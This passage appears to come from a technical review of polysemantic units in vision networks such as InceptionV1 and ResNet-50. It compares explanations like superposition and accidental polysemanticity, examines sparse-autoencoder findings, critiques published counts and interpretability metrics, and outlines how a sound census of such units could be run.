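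These units differ from 4e:55. The model's hidden layer has no ReLU, and two features can share a unit there only when one pushes its value positive and the other pushes it negative. The ReLU at the output then separates them. If both push the same way, they interfere, and the unit stops representing the weaker one. The output of a unit in InceptionV1 can't be negative, so a unit that worked this way would not fire for its second feature, whereas 4e:55 fires for both cat faces and car fronts. The model explains how two features can come to depend on one unit, but not how both come to excite it.

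Lecomte and colleagues found that noise during training can also produce accidental polysemanticity. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists a related explanation, that dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each training step, may encourage a network to keep spare copies of its features, and that these copies end up on units that already have another meaning. InceptionV1 used dropout only immediately before its classifiers, so dropout seems a weak explanation for the dog units.

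Counting how often cars and dogs appear in the same photograph wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict mixed units for features that rarely appear together. The experiments on accidental polysemanticity presented one feature at a time. If two features often appeared together, a shared unit would cause errors, and training would probably separate them.

### Predictions that differ

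The explanations differ on how a feature is distributed across units. In the accidental model, each feature ends up on a single unit, so a car would share a unit with one kind of dog. In InceptionV1, the car signal goes to several dog units, which would take several separate accidents. This is the best reason to prefer superposition in this case, but it isn't decisive. Features in the accidental model settle on single units only because of the penalty on activations, and InceptionV1 was trained without one.

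The two explanations also lead to different predictions for wider networks. Suppose a layer has 256 useful features to store. If a shortage of room causes the mixing, it should disappear once the layer has about 256 units. If accidents cause it, the number of mixed units should fall gradually, from about 64 at a width of 256 to 32 at 512 and 16 at 1,024.

The comparison is harder if the number of useful features is practically unlimited. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the room for features doubled the number of features the network learned, so the proportion of features that shared room stayed the same. A constant proportion of mixed units across many widths would therefore be evidence for a shortage of room, even though it might seem to show that room doesn't matter.

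Retraining from different random weights is a weaker test. Under either explanation, the dog units that carry the car signal could change each time, since cars could share a unit equally well with many kinds of dog. If lack of room is the cause, though, cars should have to share units in every run.

Nobody seems to have trained InceptionV1 or a similar classifier at several widths and counted its polysemantic units, but two studies come fairly close. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), Kong and colleagues split each unit into several narrower ones with fewer inputs each, which widened the network without adding nonzero weights. In networks that started with eight units and learned logical formulas with 24 input variables, this lowered the average similarity between the units' weights from 0.38 to 0.17. Dividing the inputs at random lowered it to 0.22, so most of the benefit didn't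 depend on knowing which inputs belonged together. The same widening also improved the accuracy of convolutional networks. Both explanations predict that a wider network will have less overlap, so these results don't help decide between them.

The second study, by Hollard and colleagues, covered image networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarizes its finding that narrow bottlenecks, layers with few channels between wider ones, made features interfere more and limited the gain in accuracy from larger networks. Inception modules also contain bottlenecks, since they reduce the number of channels before most of their 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions. The finding suggests that having too few channels is a cause of second meanings in image networks, but it concerns overlap between features, not how many units have two meanings.

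As of September 2026, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody had measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Several may apply to the same layer. For example, a shortage of neurons could force most features to share them, and the random starting weights could decide which features end up together.

### Features that have no unit of their own

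If features lie along directions that mix many units, it should be possible to find some that no single unit shows. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … such that a few of them at a time add up to approximately the layer's activations x:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

The dictionary has more directions than the layer has units. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many directions at once.

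In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained such dictionaries on the five earliest layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, with two to eight times as many directions as units. The dictionaries found curve detectors that fill gaps between the known units, and they also helped explain units that had been hard to describe. Earlier researchers couldn't categorize unit 44 of conv2d1, which the dictionary split into brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns. It split unit 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

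Gorton examined a "double curve" unit in mixed3b (numbered 359 in the paper's text and 349 in a caption) that responds to curves in two very different orientations. A dictionary split the unit into three directions, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more dictionaries with a heavier penalty. In these, the double-curve direction was weaker and the single-curve directions were stronger.

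We would expect this result if the unit combines two separate features, but it depends on a setting that the researcher chooses. To rule out a single hidden shape, like the tilted circle that 4a:406 detects, a researcher would have to look for a figure that contains both curves and test whether it excites the unit more than either curve does.

Gorton presented these as examples and believed they were representative, but didn't try to show this systematically. The examples also don't establish superposition. The dictionary for mixed3b covered only the layer's 5×5 branch, which has 96 units, and it contained 768 directions because Gorton chose that size. To show that the branch stores more than 96 features, Gorton would have to show that more than 96 of the directions are real and can be read back separately.

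*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a reason for caution about autoencoders, because on several common measures, those whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones. A direction can also respond to several features, just as a unit can. Black and colleagues argued that this is unavoidable for some directions when features outnumber units. They also found that the length of the activation vector matters as well as its direction, since scaling up a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar changed the network's classification to "cheetah".

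*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, a later study, covers the layers that contain the car circuit and 4e:55. It used dictionaries with 16 times as many directions as units for mixed4a to mixed4e, and allowed exactly 32 directions to be active at a time. Its examples are mostly animals. Directions for animals facing left and animals facing right in mixed4b feed one for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds directions for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs in mixed4d. For most of the animal-part directions in mixed4d, the units of the 5×5 branch make up 40 to 60 per cent of the direction, so even a feature as specific as a dog's leg is spread over more than one branch.

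The study doesn't trace the car signal. Its dictionary for mixed4d would have 8,448 directions, and any that respond to cars could be compared with the 2020 analysis of the weights. If Olah and colleagues were right, the largest entries in a car direction should belong to units that dog photographs activate most strongly. If most of the direction belonged to one or two units that respond to little besides cars, mixed4d would have a car detector.

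## How common polysemantic units are, by layer and architecture

If a shortage of units causes polysemanticity, polysemantic units should be more common in some layers and networks than in others. Few researchers have counted them, and those who did used different definitions.

| Source | Network and layer | Units examined | Activations used | Criterion | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
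| Mu and Andreas | ResNet-18 trained on Places365, last convolutional layer | 128 of 512, at random | Strongest 0.5% | Formula and pictures show unrelated things | The researchers | 40 units (31%) |
| La Rosa and colleagues | The same layer | 128, at random | All above zero, in five bands | Labels of the five bands are not all related | The researchers | About 85% |
| Dreyer and colleagues | ResNet-50, penultimate layer | All 2,048 | 100 strongest images | Two groups lie far apart according to CLIP | Software, with no fixed cutoff | "A few hundred" |
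| Dreyer and colleagues | The same layer | 5, at random | 100 strongest images | Images show separate meanings | The researchers | 3 of 5 |
| Gupta and Kumar | ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4 | 1,024 and 2,048 | 50 strongest patches | Polysemanticity index | Software | No count; layer4 scores higher |
| Bağcı and colleagues | DINOv2, a transformer, layer 12 | All 768 | Strongest responses to patches of training images | Contributions form two or more groups | Software | 673 units (88%) |

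### Why 31 and 85 per cent don't conflict

La Rosa and colleagues used a much stricter test than Mu and Andreas, because a unit's labels had to be related in all five bands, not just the top one. If a unit had a 31 per cent chance of showing unrelated things in any one band, and the bands were independent, it would pass all five with a probability of 0.69⁵, or about 0.16, so about 84 per cent of units would fail. The close match with La Rosa and colleagues' figure is partly luck, because the bands of a real unit aren't independent and the weakest band mostly has default labels. Even so, the two teams could agree about every band and still arrive at these two figures.

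Sampling error can't explain the gap. For 40 units out of 128, the standard error is √(0.3125 × 0.6875 / 128), or 4.1 percentage points, so the 95 per cent range is roughly 23 to 39 per cent. (For this layer the range is slightly narrower, 24 to 38 per cent, because the sample contained a quarter of its units.) The same calculation for 85 per cent gives a range of 79 to 91 per cent.

These ranges cover only sampling error, and the inspectors' judgement matters more. The 28 units that Mu and Andreas accepted on appearance alone account for 22 percentage points, nearly three times the sampling error.

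### ResNet-50 and DINOv2

Dreyer and colleagues singled out a "few hundred" units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, which is 10 to 24 per cent of the layer if they meant between 200 and 500. They set no cutoff and judged the number by eye from a plot of all the units. A wide gap between a unit's two groups also doesn't guarantee two meanings. They describe unit 107, one of their examples, as "shark under water", which seems like a single meaning.

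The same paper shows five units drawn at random, of which two (162 and 1804) looked monosemantic and three (141, 310 and 1657) polysemantic. Five units are far too few to estimate the polysemantic share of the layer, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Still, if the share were 15 per cent, a random five would include three or more polysemantic units only about 3 per cent of the time. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that "a few hundred" refers only to the clearest cases.

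Dreyer and colleagues had another reason to think that most units are rather monosemantic: the average distance between groups often fell when they split the images into more than two groups. This is weak evidence, because the distance would also fall for a unit with two meanings. In the earlier four-image example, the cat group and the car group are 12.5 apart on average. If each image becomes its own group, the average drops to 10, because it now includes the distance between the two cats and the distance between the two cars.

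The 88 per cent for DINOv2 comes from a transformer, so it is weak evidence about convolutional networks, but it illustrates how much the criterion matters. A unit counts if the contributions from the layer below form more than one dense group, and a detector for dog heads facing either way would pass that test. The range of activations is also wide. For their published examples, Bağcı and colleagues clustered each unit's 400,000 strongest responses, roughly the top 16 per cent of about 2.6 million (two patches from every ImageNet training image). If the count of 673 used a similar setting, it is more comparable to the 85 per cent than to the 31 per cent.

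### Depth in InceptionV1

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" (2020), the most thorough study of early layers, sorts by hand the 1,056 units of the network's first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, into families of similar features. Most units in conv2d0 are either Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at one angle, or colour-contrast detectors. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the units prefer a single long line. Mixed3a adds curves, triangles, small circles and detectors for the absence of colour.

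The units in mixed3b were harder to sort. Some are sophisticated, such as boundary detectors that combine changes in colour, fine detail and other cues, and respond whichever side the change is on. But the researchers complained that many units have no simple low-level description and aren't yet specific to any high-level feature. Some seem to be a step towards detecting animal parts, but still respond to many other stimuli.

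The researchers published the sorting as a data file for each layer, so anyone can count the units they left outside the named families, but that wouldn't be a count of polysemantic units. A leftover unit may have one meaning that nobody has a word for, as the high-low frequency detectors once did. A unit inside a family may have a second meaning that nobody noticed, because the researchers studied a few units in great detail and gave many others only a few minutes. They also described many of the families as categories of convenience.

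Elhage and colleagues wrote that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, such as the curve detectors, clearly correspond to features. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, units with several unrelated concepts first appear in mixed4d. The view that polysemantic units become more common with depth in this network rests on observations like these. They carry some weight because the people who made them had looked at a great many units, but neither source gives a number for any layer.

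People may also notice second meanings more easily in later layers. A unit that responds to cats and cars looks odd because "cat" and "car" are familiar, separate concepts. In mixed3b, a unit that responds to curves in two quite different orientations was named "double curve", which made it sound like one thing until a sparse autoencoder split it. The people who inspected InceptionV1 would probably have called only the cat-and-car unit polysemantic, even if both units had equally separate causes.

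### Does ResNet-50 become more polysemantic with depth?

Gupta and Kumar applied the same measure to layer3 and layer4 of one network. The median unit in layer4 had a higher index than three-quarters of the units in layer3, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They concluded that polysemanticity emerges with depth, as networks pack complex concepts into fewer neurons.

The index also rises when concepts are easier to name, which could produce the same trend. According to Gupta and Kumar, the top-scoring units in layer3 respond to textures and simple patterns such as fur, stripes, latticework and arches, while those in layer4 respond to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. The vocabulary for naming groups consists of 200 class names and 67 generic concepts, so about three-quarters of it describes whole objects and animals. It is therefore much more likely to contain a name that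 fits a layer4 unit than one that fits a layer3 unit.

The part of the index that compares groups with class labels has a stronger bias. Suppose a layer3 unit responds to fur and to latticework, with 25 patches of each, and all 50 patches come from photographs of different classes. Gupta and Kumar find the chance level by shuffling which patch belongs to which group. With 50 different labels, every shuffle matches the labels exactly as well as the real grouping does, so the calibrated score is 0.5, the value for pure chance. Now suppose a layer4 unit responds to the faces of one dog breed and to the wheels of one kind of car, so its 50 patches come from two classes. Almost no shuffle matches the labels as well as the real grouping, so the calibrated score is close to 1. Both units have two clear meanings, but all else being equal, the layer4 unit's index is nearly twice as high.

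Gupta and Kumar also reported how well each part of the index separates real units from the random baseline, on a scale where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect:

| Part of the index | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation into groups (S) | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Match with class labels (Q) | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Ease of naming (D) | 0.820 | 0.874 |
| All three multiplied | 0.940 | 0.987 |

All three parts improve by about the same amount. The rise in S may not be independent evidence of more polysemanticity, even though S doesn't use names directly, because S depends on distances in CLIP's space, and CLIP learned from captions, which mention dogs and cars more often than latticework. S also uses the faulty baseline that rotates all the vectors together.

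The descriptions of the top-scoring units also give reason for doubt. The list for layer4 includes dog faces, yet Gupta and Kumar's own example of a unit with a suitably low index, channel 1721, also responds to dog faces. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that the strongest images of layer4 units fall into groups that are easier to name. A fairer comparison would show people the strongest images of random units from both layers, without revealing which layer each unit came from.

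### Testing people on nine networks

Other studies measure how well people understand units, rather than how many meanings each unit has. Larger networks might have clearer units because they have room to give each feature its own unit. To test this idea, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. These included wider and deeper relatives of ResNet-50, two vision transformers, and networks trained on 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million ImageNet photographs.

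They chose 84 units from each network, each time picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. This gave every layer the same weight, whereas drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which have more units. About 30 people judged each unit, using Borowski and colleagues' task of choosing between two photographs. The reference images were nine that strongly excite the unit and nine that excite it least.

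With photographs as references, participants were right roughly 80 per cent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored below GoogLeNet. With optimized images as references, scores were lower for every network, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. A ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input scored higher with optimized images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but far lower than with photographs.

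In most of the networks, a layer's depth did not predict its score. The exceptions were the ResNet and the transformer trained on captions, where later layers were clearly easier to understand than early ones. If polysemantic units were both more common in later layers and harder to understand, scores should have fallen with depth, but they did not.

The high scores also depended on an easy test, since the new photographs were among those that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two ResNet-50s with photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where participants given optimized images as references scored close to chance. Units that were easy in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

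They considered whether the harder photographs might show a different kind of stimulus from the references, and rejected this because each unit's activations formed a single smooth peak. But many polysemantic units would probably also have a single peak. If cat faces raise a unit's activation to anything from 3 to 10 and car fronts to anything from 2 to 8, the two ranges merge into one smooth tail, so researchers can't tell from the distribution's shape how many kinds of stimulus the unit responds to.

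### Why "hard to understand" doesn't mean "polysemantic"

Participants can do well in this test even when a unit is polysemantic. Suppose half of a unit's strongest images show cats and half show cars. If the nine references are a random sample of these images, the chance that none of them shows the same kind of thing as the new photograph is 1 in 512. Participants would see cats and cars among the references, recognize either one in the new photograph, and score almost 100 per cent.

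A rarer second meaning barely lowers the score. If one strong image in ten shows a car, there is about a 39 per cent chance that none of the nine reference images shows one. The participant then has to guess when the new photograph shows a car, which happens one time in ten, and guesses wrong half the time. The overall loss is 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about two percentage points.

Pure units can also be hard for participants. The reference images for a high-low frequency detector might show birds, bottles and bicycles, and a participant who looks for a shared object will find none. The number of meanings therefore can't be inferred from a high or low score. Some polysemantic units, such as those with five or six meanings, probably are hard, but the experiment cannot distinguish them from units with one abstract meaning.

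### Scoring 70 million units by computer

Testing people is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that a test of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and whose developers tuned it to match human ratings. For a new photograph q, the method computes

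Δ(q) = (average similarity to the strong references) − (average similarity to the weak references)

It does this for the photograph that excites the unit, q₊, and for the one that doesn't, q₋. The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α · (Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)))

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. The paper gives α as 0.16, but similarities between −1 and 1 would then keep p below about 0.66, and the published scores reach 0.99. The program probably divides by 0.16 instead, and the example below does the same.

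Suppose two cats have a similarity of 0.7, two cars also have a similarity of 0.7, a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.3, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2.

| Unit | Average similarity of q₊ to the strong references | Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Half cats, half cars | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| One abstract pattern, whose images have a similarity of 0.5 to each other | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.87 |

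The program averages over all the reference images, whereas a person can match a cat to the cats and ignore the cars, so its score is somewhat more sensitive to a unit's second meaning than people's answers are. But it gives the cat-and-car unit and the abstract one the same score.

The score is a good substitute for human participants. Its correlation with the human results was 0.80 for individual units, where noise in the human data would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. For network averages the correlation was 0.98. In a further test, 236 people saw the 42 highest- and 42 lowest-scoring previously untested units in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. As predicted, the high-scoring units were easier for people than random ones, and the low-scoring units were harder.

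Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Units in more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, and scores also varied with a layer's position and width. The effect of position needn't contradict the human study, which had only 84 units per network and could have missed a modest trend. Scores might fall with accuracy because better classifiers pack more features into each unit, or because their units respond to subtler properties, so the photographs that activate a unit look less alike.

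### Comparing backbones

Other comparisons use different measures and disagree about which networks have the clearest units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* scores clarity and polysemanticity with measures checked against human judgements. Among common pretrained networks, it usually found vision transformers and the smaller, less accurate convolutional networks to be less interpretable. The result for convolutional networks is the opposite of the trend across the 835 networks, where more accurate networks tended to have lower interpretability scores.

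*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation between how interpretable a model was and its performance on any task the study examined. It compared two vision transformers trained on labels with four "foundation models", which are general-purpose models that learn from captions or unlabelled pictures. In 13,400 responses from 377 people, the foundation models were consistently harder to interpret than label-trained networks of the same size. The study tested directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single units. Its results are only indirect evidence about polysemantic units, because a network with very mixed units can still have clear directions.

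In the scores that Bağcı and colleagues gave to unsplit units, DINOv2 looks much purer than ConvNeXtV2 by the similarity of a unit's strongest images, but less pure by how well a single concept predicts a unit's activations. The first score isn't suitable for comparing networks, because it measures similarity in each network's own space, and one network may place all photographs closer together than another. The second is a better basis for comparison because it uses the same outside model to judge both networks and covers weak activations too. However, a low score could mean either that a unit has a second meaning or that it responds to a concept missing from the list.

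The units in CLIP networks with a ResNet image encoder are closer to those in the rest of the literature. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied one such network in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. The network ends in an attention layer with several heads, each of which combines the image positions in its own way, so every neuron in the final convolutional block influences the output through every head. Reducing each neuron's influence to a single direction lowers the network's ImageNet accuracy from 70.7 to 66.9 per cent. Accuracy is 69.0 per cent with two directions per neuron and 70.0 per cent with four, and there is no loss when each neuron-head pair has its own direction.

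This suggests that a neuron contributes more than one thing to the output, but it doesn't measure how many meanings the neuron has. A neuron that responds only to butterflies would also need several directions if one head used it to recognize insects and another to recognize printed fabric. Neuron 624 is close to this case. The images that activate it most show butterflies, and its combination with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. The words that best fit the neuron as a whole are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite", and a single shape could explain all three.

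Bu and Gandelsman also measured polysemanticity more directly, by how widely each neuron's ten strongest images scatter around their average. Many more neuron-head combinations than neurons had tightly grouped images, but these are raw counts. There are many times more combinations than neurons, so more of them would have tight groups even if the proportions were equal. Ten images can also be too few, because a second meaning that supplies one in ten of a neuron's strong images will be absent from the top ten about a third of the time. The networks in this study learned from captions, and there is no matching measurement for a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels.

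The most relevant comparison of architectures is in Dreyer and colleagues' appendix, where splitting a unit's strongest images into two groups helped less in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-101. This might mean that ResNet-34 is less polysemantic. If units were polysemantic simply because a layer had too few of them, ResNet-34 would be more polysemantic, since its penultimate layer has 512 units and that of ResNet-101 has 2,048. Dreyer and colleagues left the comparison between architectures for later work. The two layers also differ in their inputs, because ResNet-101 passes its features through a narrower layer in every block and ResNet-34 does not.

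### Change during training

Very little is known about when second meanings appear during training. Zimmermann and colleagues found that as a network becomes more accurate within a single training run, its units become harder to match with their own strongest images, the same pattern seen when comparing finished networks. Both results fit a gradual mixing of features, but they also fit units becoming more abstract.

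The untrained networks that La Rosa and colleagues tested got only default labels, so random units respond to nothing that the labels describe. It therefore hardly makes sense to ask how many units are polysemantic at the start of training, when there are no pure units that could become polysemantic. A useful study would record how units move during training between three groups: those with no identifiable meaning, those with one, and those with several. If second meanings come from accidents in the starting weights, many units should go straight from none to several. If they come from a shortage of room for features, pure units should acquire second meanings later, as the network learns rarer features. No such study seems to exist.

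Training settings also matter. In the SemanticLens experiments, dropout made units clearer but more redundant, and penalizing dense activations improved interpretability overall. Both results appear to conflict with research on the causes of polysemanticity, which links it to dropout and activation penalties. The findings may be compatible, since a penalty could make most units clearer while forcing a few pairs of features into shared units, and an average over all units would show only the improvement.

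### What a sound census would need

Researchers would need to sample about 360 units from each layer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between a layer with 31 per cent polysemantic units and one with 41 per cent. With 128 units per layer, they would miss such a difference more than half the time.

A census should also fix the range of activations in advance and report results for several ranges, since most of the gap between 31 and 85 per cent comes from that choice. The range needs care in layers without a ReLU, where activations can be negative. In one such layer of DenseNet-161, La Rosa and colleagues found default labels for 95 per cent of units in the middle band, around zero, but for only 5 per cent in the most negative band. Specific concepts evidently drive these units to strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. A census of only the highest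 activations would miss the concepts behind the negative ones, which matters if later layers use the negative values.

Inspectors make mistakes that don't cancel out. For example, they might recognize 80 per cent of polysemantic units and wrongly flag 10 per cent of pure units as polysemantic.

| True share of polysemantic units | Share the inspectors report |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% |
| 25% | 27.5% |
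| 50% | 45% |

A tenfold difference between two layers would shrink to about threefold. To correct for this, researchers need the two error rates, which they could measure by mixing in units whose number of meanings is already known. Adding the activations of a curve detector and a dog-head detector, scaled to the same maximum, makes an artificial unit known to have two meanings. Researchers could measure false alarms with units that have many facets but one meaning, such as the ball detector 5a:9. At least two people should judge every unit without knowing its layer or network, and report how often they agree.

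A comparison across layers and architectures would have to use the same concept list for every network, and the list would have to include textures, patterns and colours as well as objects, or early layers will look purer or stranger than they are. Researchers should then take a random subset of the units that inspectors call polysemantic and edit the images to look for a shared feature, because a unit that responds to green things can easily be mistaken for one that responds to apples and sports fields.

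Finally, the networks compared should differ in one respect at a time. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in size, age, building blocks and training recipe, so a difference in their counts of polysemantic units would have no clear cause. Training one architecture at several widths, with several random starts for each, would show how much the share of these units varies by chance and whether greater width reduces it.

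At the price per unit that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated for GoogLeNet, judging 360 units from each of its nine modules (or all 256 in mixed3a, which has fewer) would cost about 11,000 dollars, which isn't prohibitive. Their price was for choosing between two photographs, though, and looking for second meanings takes longer.
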